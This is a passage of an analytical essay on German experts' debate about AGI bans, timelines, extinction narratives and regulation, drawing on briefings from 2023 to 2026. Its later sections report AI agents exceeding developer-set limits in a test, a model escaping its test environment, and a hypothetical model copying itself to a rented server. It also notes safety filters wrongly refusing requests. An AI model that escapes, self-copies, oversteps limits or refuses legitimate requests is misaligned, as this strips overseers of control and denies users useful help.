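On this account, the cloning ban works because the people who could break it depend on German money and employers. AGI developers hardly depend on either. Hoos had just complained that the leading research takes place inside a few global companies, and a German research ministry cannot cut off their funding. Human cloning also never promised profits comparable to those the companies expect from more capable systems. Because of these expected profits, Andreas Krause in Zurich doubted that anyone could enforce a halt.

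Violations are also harder to recognize. Hoos was sure that people could agree on a definition of AGI, but the ban he described would apply to research according to its *aim*, and a laboratory can change its stated aim without changing its research. Kersting warned in the same discussion against rejecting something and then doing it under another name. A ban on training above a certain amount of computation would be easier to check, though it would also apply to research unrelated to AGI.

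A closer precedent for the pause is an open letter from the summer of 1974, in which an international group of researchers asked their colleagues to suspend potentially dangerous work in genetic engineering. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) describes the letter as the first of its kind in the history of science. Hoos and Spaeing, by contrast, were asking foreign companies to stop, and neither had any influence over them.

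The comparison still shows that a country can decide to do without a technology, especially if it would lose little. The speakers at the briefing thought a country would lose little by forgoing AGI. Hoos and Kersting both doubted there was much point in putting every ability into one system, and Heesen saw no advantage in AGI for medicine, which already had excellent specialized tools.

### Asteroids and climate change

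Hoos wanted a ban even though he did not think AGI was close. He argued that people should take the risk of an asteroid impact seriously without waiting for astronomers to find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in three years. He thought AGI called for the same caution, and said this reasoning was partly why people are cautious about human cloning.

Kersting took the opposite side, partly, he said, to keep the discussion going. He questioned whether AGI was possible at all. If AGI means a system that can solve any task, logic rules it out, because some truths have no proof that anyone could find. This argument does not apply to Hoos's definition, which requires only that a machine match humans, who cannot find those proofs either. Kersting acknowledged this second kind of definition, and for it he pointed instead to the ban on cloning.

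He had a better reply, which compared AGI to an asteroid impact. Of course people have to think about what happens if an asteroid hits us, he said, but nobody discusses that on a par with climate change. He therefore objected that the open letters had given AGI the same standing as climate change, and he did not want to discuss what happens when "an AGI from an asteroid" lands on Earth.

Hoos said he fully agreed that worrying about asteroids is no excuse for neglecting climate change, and that there were much more urgent problems than AGI. He was very worried about the 2024 elections, in which he expected about two billion people to vote. Somebody could, at least in theory, use existing generative AI to manipulate them on a large scale. Yet he was glad that NASA and serious astrophysicists study asteroid impacts, and he thought it just as legitimate, useful and wise for some AI researchers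 to study the risks of AGI, though he said the subject must not dominate the public debate.

After this concession, the two men agreed on most points. Both wanted regulation, and neither wanted anyone to build AGI. They dismissed the rumors about OpenAI's Q* algorithm as marketing and hoped for European models that use less energy. They had also founded an "AI club" together, which Kersting mentioned when the moderator asked how journalists could keep up with the field.

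They still differed over the letters. Kersting thought the letters gave AGI far too much weight, while Hoos had signed one and credited it with starting a necessary debate. His concession is hard to reconcile with his demand for a ban. A few specialists can watch for asteroids without involving anyone else, but a ban on AGI research would need legislation in several countries, and parliaments seldom pass such laws on subjects the public hardly discusses.

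## Where the two sides part, and what has happened since

The German critics and supporters disagreed about how seriously to take AGI, whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and whether ordinary regulation can keep AI under control. Three years is long enough to test some of their claims about AI.

### How near is AGI?

Nobody at the Science Media Center Germany's briefing in December 2023 thought AGI was close, though Hoos added that after the surprise of ChatGPT hardly anyone would rule out a sudden leap. According to the transcript, Kersting said he would not see AGI in his lifetime if it was defined in the most ambitious way. He remarked that ChatGPT had just turned one and still could not blow out a birthday candle. He thought machines lacked dexterity above all, such as the skill to play the cello or bake a pizza.

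These are poor tests of AGI if the term covers only intellectual abilities, as it did in Hoos's definition. A paralyzed mathematician has such abilities but cannot bake a pizza. But journalists wanted to know how anyone would recognize AGI. Heesen answered that Sam Altman could simply announce it, because nobody had defined it, while Hoos offered two tests that someone could carry out.

Hoos's first choice was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which. He cited a new paper that found machines were nowhere near passing. Liwicki agreed, and mentioned an expert who claimed to be able to spot a language model every time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations when the researchers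 had told it to adopt a persona. A longer interrogation by an expert would be harder to pass. Still, a machine had passed the test in its usual form and few people concluded that AGI had arrived, so the test was a worse yardstick than Hoos had hoped.

Hoos also argued that any AGI would have to be able to drive, since every 17-year-old can learn it. He said all the real experts thought fully autonomous driving was far off, and the trials in San Francisco no longer looked so good to him. Since then, Waymo has opened driverless taxis to the public in San Francisco and Los Angeles, while General Motors has given up on its Cruise robotaxis. Waymo's cars work within fixed service areas, so they do not yet match a teenager who can drive in an unfamiliar town. Hoos was too pessimistic about driving, but this is weak evidence about AGI, because a machine that can drive need not be able to do anything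 else.

Liwicki described language models as statistical systems that reproduce the text they were trained on, so a model trained on many mathematics exams would eventually pass one.

Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model works through many test tasks and receives rewards for solving them. Jonas Geiping, who leads an AI safety research group in Tübingen, described the effect at an SMC briefing in August 2026. According to the unedited, machine-generated transcript, he said that within two years this training took models from being unable to solve mathematics to a very good understanding at university level. Liwicki's description no longer fits, because a model that learns by solving problems does more than reproduce exams it has read.

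METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress more continuously. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, usually in software, and calculate the length of task that a model completes half the time, which they call its time horizon. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, cited a figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. From 2019 to early 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months. At that pace the rise from one hour to nearly five would have taken about 16 months, but it took less than a year. The tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the testers needed longer ones. Geiping said that by August 2026 models could keep searching for security holes for days or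 weeks, while those of six months earlier had managed only tasks of a few hours.

A model still fails half the tasks that are as long as its horizon. Longer horizons also don't translate directly into faster research. As METR (2026) explained in January, calculating the speedup also requires knowing how much time people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. But the trend is much steeper than anyone on the 2023 panel suggested it would be.

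### What the SMC's experts said in 2025 and 2026

The SMC returned to AGI in August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5. According to the SMC transcript, Hoos had not changed his mind. He defined AGI as the full spectrum of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence, and considered every existing system very far from it. He mainly cited GPT-5's logical reasoning, which he rated as very poor compared with people's. He said specialized logic programs were far better than people at such reasoning, but he saw no way that scaling or incremental improvement would ever give language models the same abilities.

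Michael Franke, a linguist at the University of Tübingen, also expected AGI to require deep conceptual changes. He gave the example of a small language model that learns to predict chess moves. It learns the rules and can track the positions of the pieces. A human player needs two or three examples to learn how a newly invented piece moves, but he thought the model would need almost complete retraining.

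Hagendorff was less sure. He replied that a language model might manage the new chess piece, because learning from a few examples was one of the abilities that had appeared unplanned as models grew. He thought the disappointment over GPT-5 had changed the mood but not the trend, and he warned against assuming that machines' current limits would last. If the trend continued, he expected machine-written code to become clearly better than human code eventually.

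Hagendorff's advice has held up best. Hoos had chosen logical reasoning to show the limits of language models. Only a year later, Geiping credited them with a university-level grasp of mathematics, which depends on logical reasoning.

Hoos could reply that developers achieved this with new training methods and not by scaling alone. Franke worried that scientists would hesitate to rely on statistical models because they need to be certain that results are valid. Computer-checked proofs largely remove that worry in mathematics. A conventional program verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the model. No such program exists elsewhere in science, so his caution still makes sense there.

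Nobody gave a date for AGI at the August 2026 briefing on the risks of large language models. According to the Science Media Center Germany transcript, Geiping said the autonomy of current models would have greatly surprised his field a year earlier. He added that people kept changing the threshold for what counts as autonomous. Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, expected autonomy to keep rising sharply because companies see money in it. She described an autonomous system as one that has tools and a task and can work out for itself which actions to take, and she distinguished this from having a will or consciousness.

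Kersting's emphasis had changed, though he neither repeated nor withdrew his forecast. In 2023 he had said that mathematics was exciting but not the essential thing. Now he praised the progress in mathematics and drug development, and warned against saying too quickly that something cannot be done. He worried that Germany discussed risks so much that it would fall behind, and compared the country to a crowd of football coaches commenting from the touchline. He also used the pizza example again, this time to make a point about safety. He argued that a model that can recite the recipe is harmless without an oven, so people can regulate what they connect it to.

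### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

The critics' charge of distraction was a causal claim, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have since tested part of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

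Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

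The headlines about extinction raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the February and June experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

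One result did point toward distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with so many tests some effects will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger June experiment showed no such effect. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

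This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that a frightening article makes readers care less about bias. It does not settle Gasser's complaint, because survey participants can rate every danger nine out of ten without having to divide limited time among them, as a parliament must. The participants also read a few headlines once, not months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, also concludes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

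There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not declined during the debate about extinction and has in some cases grown. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, since attention to those harms might have grown faster without that debate.

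On the critics' side, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Her speech shows that the statement reached the top of European politics within four months, but not which other subject lost attention or funding. Finding that out would require comparing hearings, budgets and research grants before and after the warnings.

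If the warnings shifted attention, they may have done so more among officials than among the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They concluded that campaigns centered on existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilization.

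Present harms have not gone away. At the August 2026 briefing, Lauscher said that researchers can still measure gender bias in the best models. Her group has also found that safety filters make disproportionately many mistakes when a request mentions certain groups or uses certain languages, so people lose access to useful answers. Here a measure against dangerous uses causes a present harm, a conflict neither camp discussed at the December briefing.

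### Loss of control and the limits of regulation

Heesen's objection that nobody could explain how AI would wipe out humanity has academic support. In September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil searched two large databases of scientific literature for work on existential risk from AI. They found 233 entries, removed duplicates and unsuitable papers, and examined the remaining 81 peer-reviewed contributions, where they found bold claims with little support. Many of the papers describe AI in human terms, and a considerable share invoke consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire them. Others calculate probabilities for events that nobody has observed. Almost none discuss the chips, money and political conditions that any future AI would depend on.

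The reviewers conclude that such futures are speculative "wishful worries" and should not be a priority for policymakers. Their method can't support so strong a conclusion, because they examined the arguments in a body of literature, and a claim can be true even if most of the published arguments for it are bad. They acknowledge that the databases miss some scientific views, and they excluded the blogs, books and commentaries in which much of the debate takes place. Their search also predates most of the AI agent behavior that now worries people. One of the few skeptical papers they praise casts doubt on whether AI can keep accelerating, on the grounds that hardware and research will run into limits. METR's figures show no sign of that so far.

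The most alarming warnings of 2026 came from people who work on AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over ten percent and said the company still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment.

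Hubinger's percentage is open to the reviewers' criticism because it isn't based on an observed frequency. His statement that Anthropic has no plan is less open to it, because he is in a position to know and the admission doesn't obviously help his employer. Some readers still took it for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market launch, much as Heesen had interpreted OpenAI's alignment project in 2023. But Coxon had resigned, which makes that explanation less plausible.

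In August 2026 METR added evidence from machines' behavior, reporting that AI agents had gone well beyond the limits their developers had set for them in a test. At that month's briefing, Kersting argued that the failure lay with the people running such tests. If a car in a crash test drove through the wall and hit a spectator, he said, people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at how capable the car was. He also objected when Geiping spoke of the models' "motivation", because the word implies that they have an interest of their own.

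Geiping conceded that the word might be wrong but thought it mattered little, since a system can break into a computer simply because doing so helps it finish its task. He also had a good answer to the crash test. Six months earlier, he said, nobody had imagined that a model could escape from that kind of test environment, so OpenAI may have bought a cheaper one than it should have. On his account, the precautions failed because the testers had underestimated the system. More secure test environments will help only if their builders correctly estimate how capable the next model will be.

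Asked what loss of control would look like, Geiping described a model that copies itself to a rented server where its developers cannot find it. He stressed that this had not happened, called it a question for the coming year, and noted that the recent incidents had caused no damage. Such an escape would be far from a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. But the developers could no longer withdraw a faulty model, and Heesen's product safety depends on being able to withdraw faulty products.

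The critics had proposed regulation as the remedy, but part of it has been delayed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These duties cover, among other things, software that ranks job applicants, which can cause the kind of present harm the critics wanted to address first. Gasser had objected that six months was too short to put good rules into effect, and the high-risk rules will now take effect more than four years after the pause letter.

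The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make naked images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Gasser recommended this sort of firm prohibition, and the harm it targets is already common. Lawmakers can evidently act on a present harm while the debate about extinction continues. But an outright ban is simpler to apply than a duty to manage risks, which needs standards and people able to check compliance.

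Several of the German experts have come closer to agreeing on who should do that checking. In August 2025 Hagendorff still saw no need for the state to organize safety testing, because he thought the dangers were probably not yet great enough. A year later he warned that Germany trained almost nobody for such work. Kersting, who had feared in 2023 that AGI was becoming a smokescreen, called in August 2026 for a German AI safety institute and named Britain's as a model. Lauscher wanted more independent tests because the public had learned about the recent incidents largely from the companies.

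A German institute could examine models that companies are willing to show it, but it would have less influence over how those companies train them. Geiping said that the balance between regulation and experiment was perhaps not Germany's most pressing question, because no very capable systems come from there, and that it mattered more in the United States.
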